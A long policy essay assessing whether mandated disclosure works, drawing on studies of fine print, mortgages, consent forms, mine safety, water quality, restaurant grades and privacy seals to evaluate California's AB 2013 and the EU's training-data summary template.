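Ben-Shahar and Schneider think mandated disclosure stays popular despite its frequent failures mainly because of politics. It costs the government almost nothing, and the expense appears to fall on whoever was hiding the information. It appeals to people who want free markets, because it leaves prices and products alone, and to people who care about personal autonomy, because it leaves the choice to the individual. Companies seldom fight it very hard, since they could face stricter rules instead. The US Senate voted 92 to 0 for what became the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which made lenders disclose the cost of credit. The final vote on AB 2013 in California's Assembly was also unanimous, at 75 to 0.

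Mandated disclosure seems to stay popular even when it fails. When borrowers still misunderstood their loans, Congress simplified the lending disclosures in 1980, and reformers raised the same complaints again after the 2008 financial crisis. Supporters can always blame the form and say the next one will work, and their belief is hard to test because they will sometimes be right.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about AI. It examines whether government could carry out disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and whether each would address the harm that prompted it. As Shen and colleagues summarise the argument, disclosure is easy to adopt but may not give consumers any protection they can act on. Licensing, by contrast, could require a dedicated agency and clear standards for evaluating models before sale,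 which would take months or years to establish, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*.

A legislature under pressure to act this year will therefore tend to pick disclosure, whether or not it suits the problem. But Guha and colleagues found serious mismatches in all four approaches, so their work doesn't show that a tougher approach would work better. Their work also isn't fully independent of Shen's paper, since Rishi Bommasani and Daniel Ho co-wrote both.

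Ben-Shahar and Schneider also worry that disclosure crowds out better rules, because lawmakers who have passed a disclosure law feel they have dealt with the matter. California may be an example. The day after signing AB 2013, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. His stated objections were to SB 1047's design, so the veto does not prove that AB 2013 displaced it. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, went further than AB 2013 but still relied heavily on disclosure.

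### Who opens the fine print

The best evidence on whether people look at such documents comes from software licences. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) used records of every web page that a large panel of American households visited in January 2007. They studied the 45,091 panel members who visited 66 software companies that posted their licences online but did not make customers click through them before buying. They counted anyone who spent at least one second on the licence page as a reader.

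Even by this generous standard, hardly anyone read the licences. Visitors opened one in 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, or about one visit in 2,200. Of the 3,534 people who started to pay, 6 (0.17%) had opened a licence at some point in the month. The median time on the licence page was 29 seconds, while the average licence, at about 2,300 words, would take most adults eight to ten minutes to read. The published version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covered 90 companies and again found only one or two readers per thousand shoppers.

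Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* used similar browsing data and found that making a licence easier to find had little effect on how many people read it. The few who did read it were equally likely to buy whether or not its terms were one-sided. The second result is probably a bigger problem for disclosure than the first, because better web design can't fix it.

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Under the terms of service, NameDrop could share users' data with employers and the National Security Agency, and users would give up their first-born child as payment. About 98% of the students missed these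 clauses. The software shoppers read even less, although they were spending their own money and might be expected to take more care than students in a study.

The accumulation problem is one reason people leave disclosures unread, so it would be wrong to call them all lazy. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated that an American internet user visited nearly 1,500 different sites a year. A typical policy on a popular site ran to about 2,500 words, which takes ten minutes to read. Reading each site's policy once would take about 244 hours, or roughly six working weeks, and privacy policies are only one kind of disclosure.

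### Mortgage forms

Borrowers have much better reasons to pay attention, since a mortgage is the largest debt most of them will ever have. James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, tested whether borrowers understood the forms lenders had to give them in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007). They recruited 819 people who had recently taken out mortgages, gave them the paperwork for hypothetical loans and asked questions about it. Everyone could look at the forms while answering.

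Despite decades of official effort to make credit disclosures clear, about a third of the borrowers given the official forms couldn't identify the interest rate, and half couldn't identify the loan amount. Two-thirds didn't realise that they would pay a penalty for refinancing within two years. Nearly nine in ten couldn't find the total up-front charges.

Lacko and Pappalardo gave the other borrowers their own prototype form, which listed the main costs together in plain language. The average share of correct answers rose from 61% to 80%, and the share of borrowers who found the up-front charges rose by 66 percentage points. Such a large gain from redesign alone counts against the claim that disclosure can't be fixed. It doesn't show that borrowers would get better loans. The participants had the form in front of them and a researcher asking about it, whereas at a real closing it would have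 been one document among dozens.

### Consent forms

Medicine has the longest experience of the problem. Before surgery or a clinical trial, doctors must explain the risks and alternatives, and patients usually sign a form. *Participants' Understanding of Informed Consent in Clinical Trials over Three Decades* (Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of trial participants. About three-quarters of participants knew they could withdraw at any time, and two-thirds understood the risks and side effects. Only about half understood randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. These figures had not improved over thirty years.

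A later review, *The Reality of Informed Consent* (2021) by Tomasz Pietrzykowski and Katarzyna Smilowska, found poorer understanding. In the studies it covered, only a small minority of patients understood randomisation, placebos or the risks. The two reviews differ partly because researchers test understanding in different ways, and ticking the right box is easier than explaining an idea in one's own words. But both concern clinical trials, where an ethics committee has usually approved the wording and someone has sat down with the patient. If disclosure works poorly under those conditions, it probably won't work well on a web page.

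Understanding also matters less if it doesn't change what people do. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe American state laws that required doctors to tell breast cancer patients about alternatives to removing the whole breast. Use of the less drastic operation rose by 6 to 13%, and the effect wore off within three to twelve months.

### Could a few careful buyers protect the rest?

Some economists answer that most people don't need to read anything. If enough customers compare terms, and the seller can't tell them apart from the others, the seller has to offer everyone good terms to keep the customers who compare. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde developed this argument, usually called the informed minority argument, in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979), and American scholars and judges have often used it to oppose regulation.

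A simplified version of the calculation by Bakos and colleagues shows how large the minority must be. Suppose a program sells for *p*, and good terms cost the seller an extra *c* per copy. A fraction *r* of shoppers read the licence and leave if the terms are bad, while everybody else buys regardless. Copying software costs almost nothing, so the seller earns about *p* × (1 − *r*) per potential buyer with bad terms and *p* − *c* with good ones. The seller therefore earns at least as much with good terms only if *r* is at least *c*/*p*.

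Bakos and colleagues estimated that good terms cost a company roughly 20% of the product's price, based on what companies charged for a year of maintenance and support. At least 20% of shoppers would have to read the licence to make a company offer such terms, about 200 times as many as actually did. Schwartz and Wilde's own example required 20 to 30%. One reader in a thousand can make a company offer good terms only if they cost it less than a thousandth of the price.

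The 20% is a rough guess. Bakos and colleagues did not claim that the licences were unfair, since a company may behave decently to protect its reputation. They also checked whether shoppers were learning about licences elsewhere, such as from consumer review sites, and in nearly 150,000 visits found three people who had done so.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that companies can often offer separate terms to the few customers who read carefully. The cable company Comcast let customers opt out of a clause that kept disputes out of court, but only if they found the option in the fine print and gave notice within 30 days.

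The argument that a few careful buyers protect everyone else may work somewhat better for AI. A developer can offer a careful customer a special contract, but it would rarely train a separate model for one, so an improvement to the training data reaches everybody who uses the model. Careful buyers' share of revenue also matters, and a few large companies or government departments, which employ people to read documents, may account for a lot of a developer's revenue. But these buyers can also demand information privately before signing, in which case the public summary adds little.

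### Better forms, and Bubb's reply

Ryan Bubb, a law professor at New York University, accepts much of this evidence but rejects the conclusion that governments should presume against disclosure. He thinks governments should find out which disclosures work. His best example is salad dressing. Before the United States required nutrition labels in the 1990s, manufacturers typically labelled their low-fat dressings but not their fatty ones, so shoppers couldn't tell which of the fatty ones had the most fat. After the law took effect, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that Americans may have been turning against fat anyway.

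Bubb also points out that disclosure does not have to depend on careful reading. He uses psychologists' distinction between System 1 thinking, which is quick and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. Mortgage papers are written for System 2, while a photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet appeals to System 1. One study estimated that such pictures had reduced smoking in Canada by 12 to 20%.

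It would be hard to design a training data label that works like the picture warnings on cigarette packets. Those warnings work because health authorities already know which choice they want people to make. Nobody can yet say that a chatbot trained on a particular mixture of web pages should be avoided, and an alarming label would be hard to defend in an American court as "purely factual and uncontroversial". A simple grade might suit quick readers better. Restaurant hygiene grades have worked in some cities, but they depend on inspections, and a grade for training data would too.

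Bubb disagrees with the book less than it first appears. He expects that an honest comparison of costs and benefits would lead governments to repeal many disclosure rules, but he objects that a general presumption stops people from asking why one scheme succeeded where another failed. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, would rather policymakers decide which problems need regulation and what kind would help.

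### California's consumers and the EU's specialists

These findings are a problem for California's justification of AB 2013, which was that it would help consumers compare AI systems. The software study is probably the closest guide to how those consumers will behave, because it also concerned an optional document on a software company's website. If people choosing a chatbot behaved like the shoppers in that study, about one or two in a thousand would open the training data summary. The true figure could be several times higher, since some people may care more about stolen books or private photographs than about licence terms, but it would still be tiny.

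Even consumers who read that a model's training data included copyrighted material can't use this to choose a model, because the same is true of most large models. Disclosure is more useful to borrowers, who know what to do about a prepayment penalty once they understand it. The FTC's redesigned form worked because the important facts were already on the old one, but people couldn't find them. Redesigning AB 2013 disclosures would help less, because the law lets developers omit most of the facts that would distinguish one model from another.

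The research could also matter in court. Judge Bernal left room for evidence that the summaries do little for consumers, and xAI's lawyers could look for it in studies like these. The state could answer that a few consumers do read disclosures, and that hospitals and schools are consumers too. A hospital is much more likely to read a summary than a member of the public is, though it could also ask the developer for the information directly.

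Even if most people ignore California's summaries, journalists, researchers and campaigners might read them on everyone else's behalf. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are sceptical, because consumer groups can get most information without a legal mandate and often rely on their own product tests. That is fair for loans and household appliances, but no consumer group can take a chatbot apart to see which books it learned from, and developers have mostly refused to say. A legal duty could therefore give these experts information they would not otherwise have, if it required enough detail.

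The objection is much weaker against the EU's summary, which is mainly for people with a legal or professional interest. A lawyer for a newspaper group can search a provider's list of domains for her client's web address in a few seconds, without understanding how training works or comparing twenty models. She also has a reason to look and some idea of what to do if she finds the address. Overload is hardly a problem for her, because a longer list makes the search more useful. Companies that build products on a model and researchers who study it have similar reasons to look.

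The EU also hopes the summary will help ordinary people protect their personal data and consumer rights, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider's doubts apply to them almost as strongly as they do in California. The accumulation of disclosures can affect specialists too, because each provider publishes its own summaries and has to keep revising them while it continues training. A large publisher or an organisation that manages rights for thousands of authors can pay someone to keep up, but a freelance illustrator probably can't.

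## The case that disclosure works only when designed around its users

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who ran the Transparency Policy Project at Harvard, think disclosure laws succeed mainly when they reach people who already have a use for the information, like the newspaper group's lawyer. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they analysed eighteen policies and found, much as Ben-Shahar and Schneider did, that many were ineffective or even counterproductive. But some had worked, and they tried to explain why.

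The Transparency Policy Project calls the kind of policy that can work targeted transparency: disclosure designed so that particular people will use it in a particular decision, and so push the discloser to change. The process is a cycle in which people notice the new information, understand it and let it change a choice, such as where to eat or which shares to sell. The discloser then notices the changed choices, connects them with the disclosure and reduces the harm, which is harder than improving the published figures. According to the project, both sides have to use the information routinely when they make decisions. Most people take out a mortgage only a few times in their lives, so they have no routine that could include the information.

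The theory also predicts that many of these laws will start out weak, because the burden of disclosure falls on a few companies that lobby hard, while the people who would benefit are numerous and poorly organised. The 2024 amendments to California's AB 2013 fit this well.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

One of the clearest successes involved information that was already public. American mine operators report injuries to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which also issues citations for safety violations and posts the records on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to publish this information again in those reports. Under the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), which implemented the requirement, they must include their violations, penalties and deaths. They must also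 file a separate notice, an 8-K, when they receive an imminent danger order, which is issued for a particularly serious breach.

Hans Christensen and three co-authors compared mines whose owners had to file these reports with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the reports led to about 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries. Operators report their own injuries, so they might have been hiding more of them. But inspectors issue the citations, and the similar fall in citations makes that less likely.

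The facts were already online, so the improvement probably came from putting them in financial filings too. Fund managers read those filings as part of their job, but few browse a mining regulator's website. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in an 8-K, mutual funds' total holding in the company fell more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the MSHA site. Socially responsible investment funds reacted especially strongly. The median share price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse when the company had filed an 8-K. In an earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, disclosure of an imminent danger order was associated with an average loss of 0.39% of the company's value. The two figures measure different things, but either loss is large enough to concern a chief executive.

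The improvement came with a 0.9% fall in productivity relative to mines outside the rule. Karen Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, objected that the rule covers only companies registered with the SEC, so it does nothing for miners who work for anyone else. She also thought it stretched the purpose of securities law, which is to give investors financially important information. Limited coverage is a real problem for any disclosure that works through investors, and several large AI developers have been private companies for most of their history.

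### Drinking water reports

In 1996 Congress required every community water system in the United States to prepare a yearly report for its customers. The report lists the contaminants the system detected and any violations of federal standards. The first reports appeared in 1999 and covered 1998. How a system must distribute its report depends on its size:

- up to 500 customers: provide it on request;
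- 501 to 9,999: publish it, for example in a local newspaper;
- 10,000 or more: mail it to customers;
- 100,000 or more: mail it and post it online.

In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead examined violations at 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Before large systems had to mail water quality reports to their customers, they averaged about one violation every two years. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead report that this requirement cut the large systems' total violations by 30 to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57%.

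A later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), used records from 46,900 water systems between 1990 and 2001. It matched each system that had to publish its report with a smaller one that didn't but had a similar location, ownership, water source and history of violations. After the reports began, the larger systems averaged 0.023 fewer health violations a year than before, while the smaller ones averaged about 0.016 more. The difference of 0.039 is about a third of the 0.119 violations a year typical of systems that had to publish. A fuller statistical model gave almost the same result.

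The effect of the water reports appeared immediately and was about as large in 2001 as in 1998. Fung, Graham and Weil had predicted in *Full Disclosure* that it would weaken, because water systems gained little from disclosing and there were few citizen groups to take up complaints.

Customers' choices can't explain the result either. Water systems are local monopolies, and a household that switched to bottled water for all its drinking would use only about 3% less piped water. Political pressure is a possible explanation, but Baker and colleagues found no consistent sign that systems responded more in richer, better educated or more Democratic counties. They think the most likely explanation is that managers learned from the reporting process and improved how they ran their systems. Bennear and Olmstead had earlier favoured political pressure as the explanation. They thought learning was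 unlikely because suppliers were already reporting violations to the state.

The newer explanation also has a weakness. Even the smallest systems had to prepare a report, so preparation alone can't explain why the larger systems improved more. Perhaps managers took the work more seriously when they knew the results would appear in the local newspaper, whether or not anybody read them. The national study found no consistent extra benefit from mailing the reports or posting them online, which fits this idea.

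The percentages make these results look more certain than they are. The effect disappeared in one version of the analysis, which left out systems with more than 10,000 customers and adjusted more flexibly for system size. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the federal database. Earlier research cited by Baker and colleagues found that some water systems had also timed or chosen their samples to avoid detecting violations. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2019) found that some of the agencies supervising water systems did not consistently record violations or track whether systems had issued required public warnings. Still, these results are probably the best evidence that a disclosure can reduce harm even if few people read it.

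### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurant hygiene, which restaurants could display on cards. Many of its cities soon made display compulsory. The grades fit the theory very well, because diners see them when choosing where to eat, and owners notice when customers walk past.

In 2003 the economists Jin and Leslie reported that after Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades, inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. This became perhaps the most influential finding in the field. Fung, Graham and Weil treated restaurant grading as the model of targeted transparency, relying entirely on evidence from Los Angeles. Nearly thirty jurisdictions adopted grades after the study appeared, and in 61% of the debates that later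 researchers found, someone cited the illness figure in support. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called the Los Angeles grades an "emblem of simplification".

Daniel Ho, who later co-wrote Shen's paper on AI data, also believed the finding at first. He and his colleagues were designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle when they realised hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) therefore re-examined Los Angeles, extending the hospital records from five years to 26 and adding reports of salmonella illness going back to 1964.

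The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles began grading restaurants. Its main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Egg producers tightened their safety practices, and cases fell across Southern California, including in counties that had never graded restaurants. Between 1994 and 1999, annual cases per 100,000 people fell from 25.2 to 11.8 in Los Angeles and from 24.8 to 11.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. In 1998 itself, cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County.

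Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, after the outbreak had peaked, and their comparison group included Northern California, which the outbreak had not reached. Ho and colleagues ran a placebo test, applying the same method to places that had not introduced grades. They pretended that the rest of Southern California had introduced them in 1998, and found that these imaginary grades appeared to reduce illness by about as much as the real ones. They also found that Jin and Leslie had assumed that foodborne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect of grading disappeared.

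Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They confirmed a pronounced fall relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of the south. They suggested this might be because the Los Angeles grades had also benefited neighbouring counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found it implausible that the benefit had spread from Los Angeles across a region of more than 55,000 square miles. If it had, it should have been strongest in Los Angeles and reached the other counties later. But illness had been falling throughout the region since 1994, which fits their explanation much better.

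Neither paper by Ho's team challenged the other two findings, that hygiene scores rose and that customers paid attention to the grades. Customers may therefore have used the grades as intended, and restaurants may have responded, without any measurable drop in illness. Similarly, evidence that AI developers had changed their training data in response to public criticism would not by itself show that a transparency law had made anyone safer.

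### Surgeons and their sickest patients

Disclosure can also cause harm if the discloser finds an easier way to improve the published figures than by improving its work. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. Officials adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment captures everything a surgeon can see. A surgeon who thinks a patient is at higher risk than her records show can protect his published death rate by not operating on her.

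In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and three colleagues compared elderly heart patients in these two states with similar patients elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients. The cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals, but overall, spending rose and outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients. Dranove and his colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

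Doctors described the same thing in a survey that Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein published in 1996, in which 63% of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. In New York, the adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Better surgery may explain some of that drop, but the rate is a poor measure of surgical quality because surgeons can also improve it by choosing their patients.

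Shen and colleagues warn that AI developers could similarly relabel, reprocess or cherry-pick datasets while using just as much sensitive material. For example, a developer could have one model rewrite a collection of novels, train another on the result, and describe the training data as synthetic. The developer's summary would look cleaner, although the new model had learned much of the same content.

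### Missing results from clinical trials

Some disclosure rules have an obvious user and still fail because nobody enforces them. Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, usually within a year of completing the trial. Medical researchers are highly motivated and competent users of these results. They need them to work out whether a treatment is safe and effective, and can be badly misled if the disappointing ones never appear.

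In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that, of 4,209 trials due to report results, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fined anyone. It issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than four years after the detailed rules took effect.

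DeVito and his colleagues could count the missing results because sponsors also have to register their trials at the start. California did not create a register of the AI systems that AB 2013 covers, so researchers can read the summaries developers post but have no official list to show which summaries are missing.

### Matching the disclosure to its aim

Shen and colleagues apply the same concern with users to training data. They take the purposes that legislators and campaigners give for disclosure and work out the least that a developer would have to reveal to serve each one. They distinguish five levels:

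- Level 1a describes the data, including their size, sources and processing, and whether they contain personal, copyrighted or synthetic material.
- Level 1b describes how the developer obtained the data, including licences, consent, vendors and the pay of the people who labelled them.
- Level 2a is membership access, which gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a particular item was in the data.
- Level 2b provides part of the data, such as a random sample.
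- Level 2c provides all of the data.

AB 2013 and the EU template operate almost entirely at level 1. The table gives some of the aims Shen and colleagues consider.

| Aim | Least disclosure needed | Difficulty in checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a product that does not use personal data | 1a | Users can't test for this comprehensively |
| Learn whether one's own name or likeness was in the data | 2a | A model may have learned from the data without repeating them |
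| Know that the sources were diverse | 1a and 1b | Regulators would need some access to the data |
| Judge whether the data represent the population | 2b or 2c | A sample must be large and random |
| Find out whether a model used one's copyrighted work | 2a | Confirming the answer requires the actual data |
| Know that the developer followed licensing law | 1b | Regulators may have to rely on complaints from data owners |
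| Find out whether test questions were in the data | 2a | Test performance gives only indirect evidence |
| Avoid products made with forced or child labour | 1b | Regulators may have to rely on complaints |

Ten of the fourteen aims that Shen and colleagues list need only level 1. Documentation is therefore more useful than their criticism of existing laws might suggest, provided it is true and covers the right topics. But neither California's AB 2013 nor the EU template requires developers to say how much they paid data workers, and AB 2013 requires only minimal information about licences. The other four aims need level 2, and they include the two that people probably care about most, which are finding out whether a model used their personal data and whether it used their creative work.

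A woman who wrote about her illness on a small patients' forum ten years ago might want to know whether a chatbot learned from her posts. Under AB 2013, the developer must say whether its datasets include personal information, but if the answer is yes, she still can't tell whether they include hers. She might find the forum among the domains listed under the EU template, but a small site is unlikely to be included. Even if it were, the developer might have collected only some of its pages or removed her posts during cleaning.

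She could ask the chatbot about herself. If it produced nothing about her, that would prove little, because models don't reproduce everything in their training data. An exact copy of one of her sentences would be stronger evidence but still not proof. Ken Liu, one of Shen's co-authors, and other researchers have shown that language models can complete some passages word for word without having trained on them, by combining fragments from elsewhere.

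Membership access would let her submit the post and get an answer, but someone would first have to decide what counts as a match. A search for her exact words would miss a copy with corrected spelling, a paraphrase or a translation. A looser search might wrongly match another patient's similar story. She would also have to trust the developer's answer, since only someone with access to the data could confirm it. If the answer was yes, she would still need a privacy law that gave her the right to act on it. Even an honest and complete summary would not have answered her question, which is an example of the specification gap.

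None of the fourteen aims is to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The closest aims concern data quality, where Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the real goal is sometimes to prevent biased or dangerous answers. They add that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Developers can correct for flawed data by giving some examples more weight during training, and transparency rules do not currently cover such algorithmic design choices.

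### Food labels and the enforcement gap

Shen and colleagues argue that food labels, to which supporters of AB 2013 often compare the law, are weak evidence for the value of disclosure because American regulators seldom check whether the labels are true. In 1994 the FDA found that 48% of the products it sampled at random misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped this kind of random testing. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

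Private lawsuits have not made up for this. American consumers can't sue under the federal labelling laws, so they have to bring expensive lawsuits under state laws. Competitors can sue over deceptive claims. In 2014, for example, the Supreme Court allowed POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company, to sue Coca-Cola over the label of a rival drink, although a jury later sided with Coca-Cola. The Federal Trade Commission had meanwhile acted against POM over its own health claims. Competitors may be good at finding each other's false statements, but they pursue the ones that reduce their own sales.

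A training data summary is harder to check than a food label. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but most statements in the summary are too general for an outsider to test using the model alone. The agencies that would have to investigate also have few AI experts. Even the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which have many food scientists, find checking labels too costly.

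California's penalties are a further problem. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and only public authorities can seek them. A private person who sues must show that the failure to disclose lost them money, which is difficult. An author whose book was used to train a model, for example, was harmed mainly by the copying and would do better to sue for copyright infringement. A detailed summary of the training data could help her win that case. Shen and colleagues therefore think a developer may rationally prefer a small risk of penalties under AB 2013 to a larger risk of paying copyright damages. The EU's much higher maximum fines make that choice less attractive, if the AI Office uses them.

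### Sesame and the impact gap

Even accurate disclosures may not improve anything. According to Shen and colleagues, disclosure has an impact only if readers understand it, have an alternative, and make choices that reward the behaviour the law was meant to encourage. Customers who object to copyrighted training data rarely have an alternative, since most large models were trained on it.

Sesame labeling shows how the third condition can fail. In 2023, American law began requiring food labels to declare sesame as an allergen. Some bakeries found it easier and cheaper to add a little sesame to their bread and declare it than to clean their equipment well enough to keep traces out. The labels were accurate, but people with sesame allergies had fewer breads they could safely eat.

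An AI developer can protect itself in a similar way by stating that its data may include copyrighted material, personal information and everything else on the list. Regulators rarely punish a company for admitting too much, and investigating the data would cost far more than making a broad admission. If all developers did this, customers could not tell the careful ones from the careless ones, and developers would gain no advantage by being careful.

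### How training data summaries compare with the successes

The mine and water disclosures reported harm, or violations of rules meant to prevent harm. A company with fewer mining injuries is clearly safer, and a water manager who reads that the supply contained bacteria knows what has to change. Training data summaries mostly report what data went into a model, and the effect of that data on the model's safety is usually unknown.

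Both disclosures also depended on regulation that already existed. Mine inspectors issued the citations, and federal law limited contaminants in water long before customers received any reports. Bennear and Olmstead describe disclosure in this setting as a complement to regulation. Training data summaries have much less regulation to support them, since developers write their own and the law sets hardly any limits on which lawful material a model may be trained on.

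The EU template meets the conditions in *Full Disclosure* better than California's law does. Because its form is standard, a publisher's lawyer can look in the same place for every model before deciding whether to ask for a licence, complain or sue. Developers notice copyright claims, and can respond by paying for the work or leaving it out. The full cycle, in which users act on a disclosure and developers respond, is therefore plausible for copyright, at least for sites large enough to be listed, but much less plausible for California's consumers.

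If the mining study is right, it also matters where information is published. Developers post their AB 2013 summaries on their own websites, much as the regulator posted the mine records on its site.

Developers might still learn something from preparing the summaries, as water managers may have done. A company that has to rank the domains it scraped must count them, and may find sites it wishes it had not used. But water managers had to publish how many times they had broken a safety limit. The nearest equivalent in the EU template is the question about illegal content. Developers answer it by describing the measures they took, and do not have to say how much illegal content they found.

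## Whether disclosure makes people more confident than they should be

A training data summary does little damage if nobody reads it, but it would do real harm if it made people trust a model more than they should. Readers might assume a product is safe just because a summary exists. Companies might feel freer to behave badly once they had disclosed what they were doing, and legislators might consider the matter settled and delay stronger rules. Research outside AI shows that disclosure can mislead readers and make the people disclosing less scrupulous, although often it does neither. The worry about legislators is based mostly on historical cases. Nobody seems to have tested any of these effects with an actual training data summary.

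### What people think a privacy policy promises

Nearly every commercial website has a privacy policy, which describes what the company does with visitors' data. The policy can allow the company to sell that data to anyone who will pay, but most Americans don't realise this. In *Persistent Misperceptions*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018) brought together six national surveys of internet users from 2003 to 2015, and in every one most of the people who gave an answer got it wrong. In 2009, 73% believed that a site with a privacy policy couldn't share their information with other companies without permission. By 2015 the figure for almost the same question had fallen to 63%. These percentages leave out people who weren't sure, and counting them lowers the 2009 figure to about 62%.

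Joseph Turow, who studies media at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Pew Research Center that many people never open a site's privacy policy and just look at the label, which sounds like a promise of privacy. He and his co-authors suggested that the FTC reserve the phrase "privacy policy" for sites that don't share data without permission. Other sites could use a plainer title, such as "what we do with your information".

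The surveys recorded beliefs and not behaviour, so they are strong evidence that people misread the label but weaker evidence that it makes them careless. People can also misunderstand a document while distrusting the industry that wrote it. A later survey, *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023), found that Americans believed companies' use of their data harmed them and felt helpless to control it.

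The term "training data summary" sounds less reassuring than "privacy policy", so it may mislead readers less. The risk is probably greater on a sales page, where a developer could truthfully write that its chatbot complies with California's AI transparency law. A head teacher might easily take this to mean that somebody had checked the chatbot.

### The TRUSTe seal

In the early years of online shopping, companies could pay to display a seal on their websites as a sign of good privacy practice. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the sites that carried it with the rest of the web's most popular sites, about half a million in all. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses to count the junk mail that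 followed, and installed their downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Edelman points out that a seal should raise a sensible person's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. By his figures, untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to carry the TRUSTe seal, so a well-informed shopper should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it.

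TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' descriptions of themselves and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, checked its applicants more carefully. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, but the numbers are too small to show that its sites were more trustworthy than average. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones.

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study by saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also complained, fairly, that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid, such as junk mail. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But in 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than a thousand of the yearly checks it claimed to make.

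Edelman had less evidence that shoppers believed the seal. He notes that companies could easily test whether it increased their sales, and that hundreds kept paying for it.

Bad sites sought out the seal because it was voluntary and easy to get. Training data summaries are compulsory, so this can't happen in the same way. If every developer publishes one, the existence of a summary should not change a reader's confidence in the developer, and only its contents can be informative.

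### Disclosures that raise trust by accident

Even a disclosure that should make people wary can have the opposite effect. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviews experiments on this by Sunita Sah, a former doctor who now studies organisations at Cornell University. She and her colleagues read transcripts of more than 250 consultations in which surgeons told men that they had early prostate cancer. Surgery and radiation had similar results for these patients, and some surgeons volunteered that, as surgeons, they were biased towards surgery. Of the patients who heard this, 71% later chose surgery, compared with 26% of the others.

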